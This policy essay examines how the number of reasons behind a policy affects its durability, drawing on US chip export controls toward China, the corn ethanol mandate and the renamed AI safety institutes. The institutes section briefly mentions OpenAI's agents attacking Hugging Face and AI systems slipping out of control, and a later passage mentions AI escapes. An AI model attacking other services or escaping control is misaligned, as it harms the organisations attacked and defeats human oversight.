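Nvidia still sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to Chinese customers in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November it announced that it had stopped shipping them. It didn't explain why or say whether the halt was permanent.

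A day earlier, the Commerce Department had issued a rule restricting chip rental. Since 19 November, data centres outside the US have needed a licence to supply Chinese companies with large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips. Those that already do so have 90 days to get a licence or drop the customer. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports that exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, where the department sees a high risk of smuggling. Purely commercial work, such as running a social media service, is exempt. This exemption may be hard to police, because Alibaba and ByteDance build advanced models alongside their commercial businesses.

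### Purposes that favour selling

Between 2022 and 2026 the controls gained at least three new purposes: bargaining with China, raising revenue, and keeping Chinese developers dependent on American technology. All three helped to loosen the controls, so having more purposes did not make the policy more secure.

Bargaining became part of the controls with Nvidia's H20 chip. On 9 April 2025, the day the government raised tariffs on Chinese goods to 125%, it told Nvidia that the company needed a licence to sell the chip to China. When the government reversed course in July, officials claimed for the first time that the ban had been meant as leverage all along, according to Rhodium Group. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick suggested that the US had relented in return for rare-earth magnets, which American factories need. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had earlier told the Senate that there would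 be no such trade.

The officials may have invented this purpose afterwards. Either way, a control is useful in a bargain only if the government is willing to give it up. A negotiator wants to lift it in return for a large enough concession, while someone who supports it to keep chips from the Chinese military wants it to stay whatever China offers.

Revenue is similar, because the tariff raises money only when chips go to China, and a total ban would raise none. If the tariff applied to the full $2.4 billion of sales in the quarter to October, it raised about $600 million, which is a small sum for the US government.

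New purposes can weaken the case for a policy even if it serves its original purpose as well as before. Suppose that, compared with unrestricted sales, a ban brings 10 units of security and costs 6 in lost business, so it is worth 4. The government then decides that it also wants revenue and concessions from China, and values each at 3. A permanent ban provides neither. Sales under a tariff, agreed as part of a trade deal, provide both, so they are worth 6 and are better than the ban even if they add nothing to security. If the government had added only one of these purposes, selling would be worth 3 and the ban would still be better.

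The third purpose, dependence, reverses one of the original reasons. The Biden administration denied China chips to preserve America's lead, and the Trump administration argued that selling them would preserve it better. Someone who supported the controls only to preserve that lead could therefore switch sides without changing goals. Switching would be much harder for someone who wanted to keep chips from China's military.

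### Would sales keep China dependent?

Supporters of sales think a ban protects Chinese chipmakers from competition. Huang argues that it guarantees companies such as Huawei a large home market, where they can improve their products before selling them abroad. If Chinese developers keep building on Nvidia's chips and software, they will remain customers and Huawei will find it harder to catch up. Huang accepts some limits for national security, but told lawmakers that America is stronger when its companies "compete — and win", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). Nvidia gains from this argument. Kessler similarly defended the January rule, saying controlled sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem.

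CSIS adds that the controls have led China to speed up its efforts to make its own chips. It also answers the objection that every H200 sold to China means one fewer chip for an American customer, arguing that Nvidia can't simply switch production between the H200 and its newest chips because they need different manufacturing and packaging.

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, replied in January 2026 that China will build its own chip industry whatever the US does, but that this will take many years and American chips would help Chinese AI companies in the meantime. Anthropic competes with those companies, so Amodei has an interest in the matter too.

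Rhodium Group had already pointed out in July 2025 that the plan gave Beijing an extra reason to support its own chipmakers. If the US allows better chips into China whenever Chinese ones improve, each Chinese advance forces the US to relax its controls. After three years of restrictions, Chinese companies will also want an alternative in case the US reverses its policy again. Rhodium Group added that the plan assumed Beijing would not interfere, although Chinese leaders wanted to end the country's dependence on American technology.

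Beijing did interfere, by limiting imports. The limits partly support Huang, since they suggest that Chinese officials also expected Nvidia's chips to hold back domestic ones. But they also prevented much of the dependence the US wanted, because China let in only some of the chips and could stop at any time. Tang and Tran think Chinese companies may use the H200 temporarily while domestic production grows. The evidence since then is mixed. The Chinese developer DeepSeek plans to train its next major model mainly on Huawei chips in 2027, while other large companies still rely heavily on Nvidia's software for training.

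In *Jensen Huang or no Jensen Huang, China has an AI problem*, the historian Miller mentions analysts who made a similar argument about renting. They thought that letting Chinese companies rent American chips could give the US leverage if the companies came to depend on them. The November rule will test this. Tencent's president said it "sets everyone back in China", which suggests that Chinese companies had come to rely on rented chips. But this leverage is useful only if the US is prepared to cut off access, and some smaller data centres may respond by smuggling their chips into China.

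### What held and what gave way

The US has kept its ban on selling China the most advanced chips, including Nvidia's Blackwell and the newer Rubin, and Trump has repeatedly supported keeping Blackwell from China. The US eased restrictions on less advanced chips, first the H20 and then, a few months later, the H200. This distinction applies to legal sales, and Chinese developers seem to have used Blackwell chips anyway.

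The bar on the best chips looks secure under the removal test. Without the military reason, a person could still support it to keep America ahead, and someone who didn't care about America's lead could still support it to deny the best chips to China's military. The safety and repression reasons could each be removed without changing the result. But all four reasons assume that the bar keeps Chinese developers from getting chips they need. If they could do equally well without American chips, or could smuggle in as many as they wanted, the bar would achieve nothing and would still cost American companies sales.

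Support for the controls was also broad. In January 2026, the month of the rule that eased H200 sales, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–2 for the AI Overwatch Act. Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* reports that the bill, as introduced, would give Congress 30 days to block certain chip exports to China. But current law lets the Commerce Department allow exports without asking Congress, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Supporters had many reasons for the controls, but the president and a few officials could loosen the controls on their own, so other people's reasons did little to protect them.

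The line the government drew between the H200 and Blackwell fits a single dominant aim, staying ahead of China, much better than it fits the military reason. Selling an older chip while holding back the newest could keep China behind and dependent. The military reason doesn't explain the line, because the H200 is still well suited to training large models and the government licensed sales to companies that the Pentagon lists as linked to the Chinese military. The number of reasons can't explain it either. Trump's officials and the senators who opposed them mostly shared the aim of staying ahead and disagreed about how to achieve it.

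A possible rival explanation is that the bar lasted partly because Nvidia had so much demand elsewhere that it lost little by keeping its best chips out of China. Nvidia's total revenue more than doubled in a year, to $115.8 billion in the quarter to October, and licensed chips sold to China made up about 2% of that. Huang told senators that the highest-end chips should go to American companies.

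All four original reasons were available both in December 2025, when the government loosened the controls, and in November 2026, when it closed the loophole on renting chips, so the number of reasons can't explain why the rules tightened again either. Between those dates, evidence of smuggling and renting grew, and both received far more public attention.

Congress may soon make some of the controls harder to reverse. According to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, its leaders had agreed by early December 2026 to attach three bills to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-level chips to China for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act would require a way to track advanced chips abroad, and the Match Act would further restrict sales of chipmaking machines. Neither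 house had held a final vote, and a year earlier Nvidia and the White House got a similar measure removed from the defence bill. The chip ban would start one generation above the H200, so it would put into law the part of the controls that had stayed in place.

A single case can't show how much the number of reasons matters. Nobody knows whether Trump would have allowed Blackwell sales too if fewer people had supported the controls. The dominant aim also has to be inferred from what officials said and did. And American presidents have unusual freedom over exports, so a law that only Congress can change might have held up better with the same reasons behind it.

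The controls on chipmaking machines are a rough comparison. The US imposed them to slow China's production of its own chips, and kept them while easing the controls on chip sales. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the machine controls crucial in June 2026. Rhodium Group had predicted in 2025 that they would stay, because someone who wants China to depend on Nvidia also wants Huawei to have trouble making chips. The new goal of dependence therefore weakened the case for restricting chips but strengthened the case for restricting the machines.

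## When differing reasons can carry a long-term commitment

Having several different reasons helps a law that continues by default much more than it helps a commitment that needs constant renewal. A law stays in force until enough legislators agree to change it, while other commitments last only as long as people keep choosing them. A legislature votes on an agency's budget every year, for example, and a country complies with a treaty only as long as it wants to. Officials could loosen the chip controls by approving licences one at a time, without asking Congress to repeal a law, which is usually harder.

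### A model of fading reasons

Suppose a policy has three independent reasons, each held by a different group. Every year, each reason has a 10% chance of permanently losing its group's support, perhaps because events disprove it or the group loses interest. The chance that a given reason lasts ten years is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

If one group is enough to block repeal, the policy lasts as long as any of the reasons does. Its chance of surviving ten years is 1 − (1 − 0.35)³, or about 72%. If two of the three groups have to vote to renew the policy, the chance is 28%, which is lower than the 35% for a policy with one sufficient reason and a single group that can renew it alone.

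| Years | One reason, enough alone | Three reasons, any one blocks repeal | Three reasons, two needed to renew | Three reasons, all needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 93% | 63% | 21% |
| 10 | 35% | 72% | 28% | 4% |
| 20 | 12% | 32% | 4% | 0.2% |

If *s* is the chance that a reason still holds, the chance that at least two of three hold is 3*s*² − 2*s*³. This is higher than *s* only while *s* is above one half, which at these rates lasts about six and a half years. A coalition that needs two of its three groups is therefore slightly safer than a single group until then and less safe afterward. The last column applies to a treaty among three countries that collapses if any of them leaves.

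How long each reason lasts can matter more than how many there are. One sufficient reason with a 2% annual chance of failing has an 82% chance of lasting ten years and a 67% chance of lasting twenty. It does better than three blocking reasons that each have a 10% annual chance of failing.

These results change if a single event can end all three reasons. Suppose half of each reason's annual risk comes from such an event, such as an election that removes all the policy's supporters from office. The policy that any one group can protect then has a 56% chance of lasting ten years, down from 72%. But the policy that needs two groups has a 37% chance, up from 28%, because if one reason survives, the others are now more likely to survive too.

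A policy can also lose a reason by succeeding. If it fully meets one group's concern after five years and that group stops caring, its chance of lasting ten years falls to 58% when any one group can block repeal, and to 12% when two groups must renew it. Whether the group should stop caring depends on whether the danger would return without the policy. A town can stop paying builders once they finish a flood wall, but it has to keep maintaining the wall. Incident reporting is more like maintenance, although a few quiet years could persuade people that they no longer need it.

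### How long laws and programmes last

The 10% rate is invented, and real rates are hard to measure. Eric Patashnik, a political scientist, told the Niskanen Center that people think government programmes are immortal because they notice the survivors, such as Social Security, and forget the rest. Patashnik cited research by Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell, who found that a programme has a 4–5% chance of "mutating or dying" in each of its first ten years. At that rate, 60–66% of programmes would survive their first decade intact.

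Repealing a law is harder than passing one. *Undoing Past Policies* describes a study by Ragusa and Nate Birkhead of every bill introduced in Congress over 60 years, which found that repeals were less likely to pass either chamber than new laws, amendments, reauthorisations or spending bills. People who write a new law can trade votes and adjust its terms until a varied coalition accepts it, but a pure repeal offers only two outcomes, keeping the law as it is or returning to the situation before it.

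Ragusa and Birkhead also found that repeals are most likely in a law's first ten years. For example, Congress repealed the Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act a year after passing it (Econlib, *The 1989 Repeal of an Entitlement*).

Real programmes become less likely to fail as they age, which is the opposite of what the model predicts. In the model, a policy with three blocking reasons has a 0.1% chance of failing in its first year and about a 6% chance in its tenth, because it gradually loses its spare reasons. The pattern in real programmes may be partly because the weakest programmes fail first. Ragusa adds that new laws create groups with something to lose, who then lobby to keep those laws.

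A policy may also last because people stop paying attention to it. An economist compared more than 800 US state policies that had narrowly passed or narrowly failed in referendums since 1900. A century after the vote, just under 80% of the policies that narrowly passed were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that narrowly failed. Interest in the policies faded after the vote, and the economist found no sign that they created their own support. Policies that kept attracting attention were less likely to last, which is a bad sign for AI laws, since AI will probably stay in the news.

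These studies measure how long policies last, but not how many reasons supported them. The closest evidence is about the coalitions that pass laws. In *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, Maltzman and Shipan (2008) found that laws made by diverse coalitions are less durable than laws made by strong, unified ones. Congress was more likely to amend a law if different parties had shared power when it passed, or if the House and Senate had been far apart ideologically.

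This finding is only indirect evidence against the idea that a broad coalition makes a law secure. Maltzman and Shipan counted a law as changed even if Congress strengthened it, and they measured political differences rather than differences in reasons. Supporters' reasons can vary within a party and overlap across parties. *The roots of legislative durability*, a dissertation covering 268,935 provisions of federal law from 1789 to 2012, found that the most durable provisions had gone through long deliberation and usually several committees. A diverse coalition that argues over the details may therefore produce a more durable law than one that avoids the argument to get a quick vote.

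Concessions made to pass a law can also weaken it later. Scheffler (2024) calls these "enactment-entrenchment tradeoffs" and uses them to explain why several major provisions of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, have disappeared. Republicans failed to repeal the whole law in 2017, but they cut the penalty for being uninsured to zero. A count of laws still in force would include the Act but would not reflect this change.

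Ragusa and Birkhead found little evidence that Congress repeals laws because they work badly. Repeals mostly happen when a united party wins control after a long time out of power. A law can therefore remain in force after a good reason for it no longer applies, or be repealed while that reason still holds.

### The corn ethanol mandate

The US Renewable Fuel Standard has lasted even though people no longer agree about one of the original reasons for it. It requires fuel companies to use set amounts of biofuel, mostly ethanol from corn. Congress created it in 2005 and greatly expanded it in 2007, with a target of 36 billion gallons a year by 2022. Corn ethanol could supply up to 15 billion gallons a year from 2015. Holzman (2008), in *The Carbon Footprint of Biofuels*, gave energy independence and slowing climate change as motives for the policy. Corn growers also had a financial motive,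 and the law requires regulators to consider rural development and farm prices.

To serve the climate purpose, corn ethanol had to produce at least 20% less greenhouse gas than gasoline over its whole life cycle. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) predicted that it would narrowly meet this requirement by 2022.

In *Environmental outcomes of the US Renewable Fuel Standard*, Lark, Hendricks and colleagues (2022) concluded that the standard had failed. They compared what happened between 2008 and 2016 with an estimate of what would have happened under the weaker 2005 version of the mandate. The 2007 expansion raised corn prices by about 31% (plausible range 5% to 70%). Farmers responded by growing more corn and keeping an extra 2.1 million hectares under crops. Ploughing grassland releases carbon from the soil, and corn needs a lot of fertiliser, which gives off nitrous oxide, a greenhouse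 gas.

Lark and colleagues put their figure for these domestic emissions into three existing estimates of ethanol's total emissions, from the EPA, California's regulators and Argonne National Laboratory. The middle columns below show each estimate before and after this change. The last column is a rough calculation of the results if Lark and colleagues had overstated the carbon losses from land tenfold but were right about fertiliser.

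| Source of the other figures | Original estimate, compared with gasoline | With Lark and colleagues' figure | With a tenth of their land carbon losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPA | 21% lower | 24% higher | 4% lower |
| California | 24% lower | 12.5% higher | 16% lower |
| Argonne | 42% lower | 3% lower | 32% lower |

Within weeks, Taheripour, Mueller and colleagues (2022) responded in *Comments on “Environmental Outcomes of the US Renewable Fuel Standard”* that the losses were overstated. The Renewable Fuels Association (2022), an ethanol trade group, quotes their conclusion that "questionable assumptions" and a simple model had inflated the emissions estimate. Two of these critics work at Argonne, whose model gives ethanol its best score.

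The US Department of Agriculture later checked Lark and colleagues' figures in its *Review of Recent PNAS Publication on GHG Impacts of Corn Ethanol* (2022). Most of the newly ploughed land had been in a federal scheme that pays farmers to keep fields under grass, usually for 10 to 15 years at a time. The figures imply that each acre lost about 73 tonnes of carbon dioxide. To store that much in 15 years, an acre would have had to absorb almost 5 tonnes a year, but the department's model uses 0.4. Even if the land had been under grass for 30 years, the implied rate would be six times the department's.

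Lark and colleagues had already answered much of this in *Reply to Taheripour et al* (2022). They said that many fields stay in the scheme for more than one contract, that their soil data included grassland with a history of farming, and that nobody had properly checked the rival models against field measurements. They also denied counting some nitrous oxide twice.

The argument about soil doesn't settle whether ethanol passes the 20% test, as the last column of the table shows. Even if the land losses were a tenth as large, ethanol would fail on the EPA's other figures and on California's, but pass easily on Argonne's. Lark and colleagues themselves warn that swapping one figure into another model is no substitute for a full analysis. The climate case for the mandate is much less secure than it seemed in 2007, but nobody has shown that it is false.

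The mandate has grown anyway. The law set amounts only through 2022, and the EPA now sets them. EPA's *Renewable Fuel Standard (RFS) Program* (2026), published on 1 April, raised the total requirement for 2026 and 2027 by more than 15% over the previous three years. The rule keeps the share that corn ethanol can fill at 15 billion gallons, although the agency expects actual supply to fall short. Its main stated aims are energy independence, energy security and support for rural communities. The agency must still consider climate change, but the law doesn't specify how much weight to give it.

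Supporters' arguments have shifted in the same direction. In a separate announcement, the EPA said the rule would bring over $10 billion to rural economies and create more than 100,000 jobs. RFD-TV's *EPA Finalizes Long-Awaited “Set 2” Renewable Fuel Standards* quotes the head of the ethanol trade group praising the rule's benefits for farmers, energy security and fuel prices.

The mandate is now changing in ways that fit farmers' reasons for supporting it. The EPA plans to give imported biofuels less credit from about 2028, which helps American growers but has no obvious benefit for the climate. It has also stopped counting renewable electricity for vehicles as a fuel under the scheme, because it decided that electricity doesn't meet the law's definition.

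The energy reason has weakened too, since the US now exports more petroleum than it imports. The farm reason has held up best, probably because the mandate gave ethanol producers and corn growers a large business to defend. People who supported the mandate only to help farmers still have what they wanted, while those who supported it for the climate have a larger programme with a doubtful benefit. The mandate is a convenient example because it survived, and a policy that collapsed when it lost a reason would have left fewer rules to study.

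### The renamed AI institutes

Governments can change an agency's purpose more easily than a law's. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and the US announced its own the same month. Both were set up to study the dangers of advanced AI and test new models for them, and neither had its own statute.

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would concentrate on risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. In June the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its new duties included agreeing voluntary standards with companies, testing models for national security risks, assessing foreign AI systems and resisting burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

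Both were still operating in the second half of 2026. According to the Institute for Progress, the British institute had reported less complicated security incidents similar to the one in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. So the British institute still deals with AI systems that slip out of control, despite its new name.

CAISI had won new support but lacked some of what it needed. The Institute for Progress wants it to have 184 staff and a direct line to a senior official in the White House or cabinet, and calls the budget it proposes a minimum. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, has also recommended $50–100 million a year for CAISI. Such a group might have been less willing to back a body with "safety" in its name.

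Whether the original supporters still have what they wanted depends on why they supported the institutes. Those who wanted the government to test whether models can help build weapons or attack networks have most of what they wanted in both countries. Those worried about loss of control still have much of what they wanted in Britain. In the US, they have a testing body that could do more, and the Institute for Progress is asking it to write guidelines for AI that improves very quickly. Those who wanted the institutes to study discrimination have lost out, because Britain ruled that work out and CAISI's stated duties don't include it.

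National security was the one reason that governments of different parties could accept, and it is probably why both institutes survived. A renamed institute may still be better than none for the people whose purpose lost out, because a later government could ask its staff to return to the old questions, which would be much quicker than hiring and training new people. But the institute's survival can also hide what those people lost. A campaigner who counts the institutes as a success for AI safety should check which of their tests would have stopped if the governments had closed them.

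### When different reasons are a weak basis

Some reasons are short-lived by nature. Narayanan and Kapoor's wish to reduce uncertainty about AI is a good reason for incident reporting now, but it weakens as people learn more. Bargaining, one of the purposes the chip controls gained, is even shorter-lived. In the model, a reason with a 50% chance of failing each year has only a 0.1% chance of lasting ten years, so a policy that starts with one such reason and two ordinary ones soon has only the two ordinary ones.

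A coalition is also at risk if it depends on a partner with a cheaper alternative. Suppose an AI company supports mandatory audits because they reassure its customers. The audits bring it 5 units of benefit and cost 3, for a net gain of 2. Then an insurer offers a certificate that brings 4 units and costs 1, for a net gain of 3. The company now does better by backing the certificate instead, although the audits work as well as before. Losing its support may not matter if the audit law stays in force by default, but the law could lapse if it needs the company's allies to renew it. This kind of agreement is a modus vivendi, and it can fail even if nobody's beliefs about AI change.

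When a policy's costs come before its benefits, every other weakness it has gets worse. Suppose a policy costs 10 units at the start and brings 20 after ten years if it is still in force. Ignoring any discount for delay, it is worth adopting if it has more than a 50% chance of lasting that long. With three reasons from the model, it meets that threshold if any one group can block repeal, but not if two groups have to renew it. The Medicare law that Congress repealed in 1989 had a similar problem, because some older people had to start paying for it before all its benefits began.

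Preventing an AI catastrophe is harder still, because success would mean that nothing happens. After ten years without a disaster, one supporter of a safety law may conclude that it worked and another that the danger was never real. If they haven't agreed in advance on what would count as success, their disagreement can grow with each year that passes without a disaster. Intermediate measures help, such as how many escapes developers catch before an AI system reaches the internet. But these measures can also mislead, since a fall in reported escapes may mean that developers have stopped looking.

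### Remedies and what they cost

A review date gives people a chance to fix a policy after one of its reasons fails, and it can win support from sceptics who would refuse a permanent law. Its effect depends on whether the law continues or expires if nobody acts. If the law continues, the review does little harm, though it may also do little good. If the law expires, its supporters lose the advantage of having it as the default, which in the model could cut the law's chance of lasting ten years from 72% to 28%.

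Governments often miss the dates. The EPA should have set the biofuel amounts for 2026 by October 2024 and those for 2027 by October 2025, but published both in April 2026. National Taxpayers Union's *Reform Legislation Would Help Sunset Outdated Federal Programs* criticises Congress for often funding programmes after their legal authority has lapsed. An expiry date is therefore less likely to end a policy than the model suggests, but it also fails to force the serious review that was the reason for having it.

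*If-then triggers* set out what will happen if AI reaches a particular level. The Institute for Progress proposes them for AI research done by AI systems. If this research crossed a danger threshold, companies would have incentives to move staff and computing power into safety research or into spreading existing AI more widely. The institute notes that people disagree partly because they expect different amounts of automation, so a threshold could let them compromise, since sceptics can accept a rule they expect never to apply.

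Such agreements are easier to sign than to keep. If a company thinks it has a 5% chance of crossing the threshold and would lose 100 units by doing so, its expected loss on signing is only 5. If it does cross the threshold, it loses the full 100, so it has a strong reason to dispute the measurement. It may also hold the only evidence. The Institute for Progress points out that no law requires companies to disclose most of the relevant information.

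The biofuel mandate has two kinds of trigger, and only one has worked. If the supply of cellulosic fuel, which comes from sources such as crop waste and landfill gas, falls short, then under the law the EPA "shall reduce" the amount required. For 2025, the agency cut it from 1.38 to 1.21 billion credits. The law also allows changes if the mandate does severe environmental harm, but as of 2022, according to Lark and colleagues, the agency had never adjusted the amounts for this reason. Shortages are easier to measure than environmental harm, and the law gives the agency less choice about how to respond to them. An AI trigger would work better if it specified a number, who measures it and what must follow, though agreeing on those three things may be as hard as agreeing on an ordinary rule.

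Legislators can also write each purpose into the law so that later officials have to consider it, but a list of purposes does little by itself to constrain them. The biofuel law names climate change, wildlife and water quality, but the EPA can weigh them against other factors, and the courts have largely upheld its choices. The law's numerical minimums are firmer. The agency can't require less than a billion gallons of biomass-based diesel, and advanced biofuels must make up at least 27.3% of the total, the same share as in 2022.

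Precise promises, however, leave less room to adapt. US state constitutions with more provisions for particular interests have tended to be replaced sooner, because political change was more likely to make them outdated. A law that defined dangerous AI models by today's measure could also become outdated within a few years.

The last remedy is to find one reason that most of the parties can continue to accept, even if each also has other reasons. This is closer to Rawls's overlapping consensus. For AI, a good candidate is that governments should know what the most capable systems can do. People who fear disaster need that knowledge, and so do people who want to show that a restriction is unnecessary. The reason doesn't depend on when human-level AI arrives, and it would still hold if one party's forecasts turned out to be wrong.

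A reason that nearly everyone can accept may justify only modest policies. For example, governments can learn what AI systems can do without limiting any of them. The renamed institutes also show how a widely accepted purpose can displace the others. Relying on one reason also leaves a policy vulnerable if the reason fails.

An international ban on superintelligence would need a much stronger shared reason, because governments would have to keep enforcing it against their own companies. If three countries must all comply and each has a 1% chance of leaving in any year, the ban has a 74% chance of lasting ten years and a 22% chance of lasting fifty.
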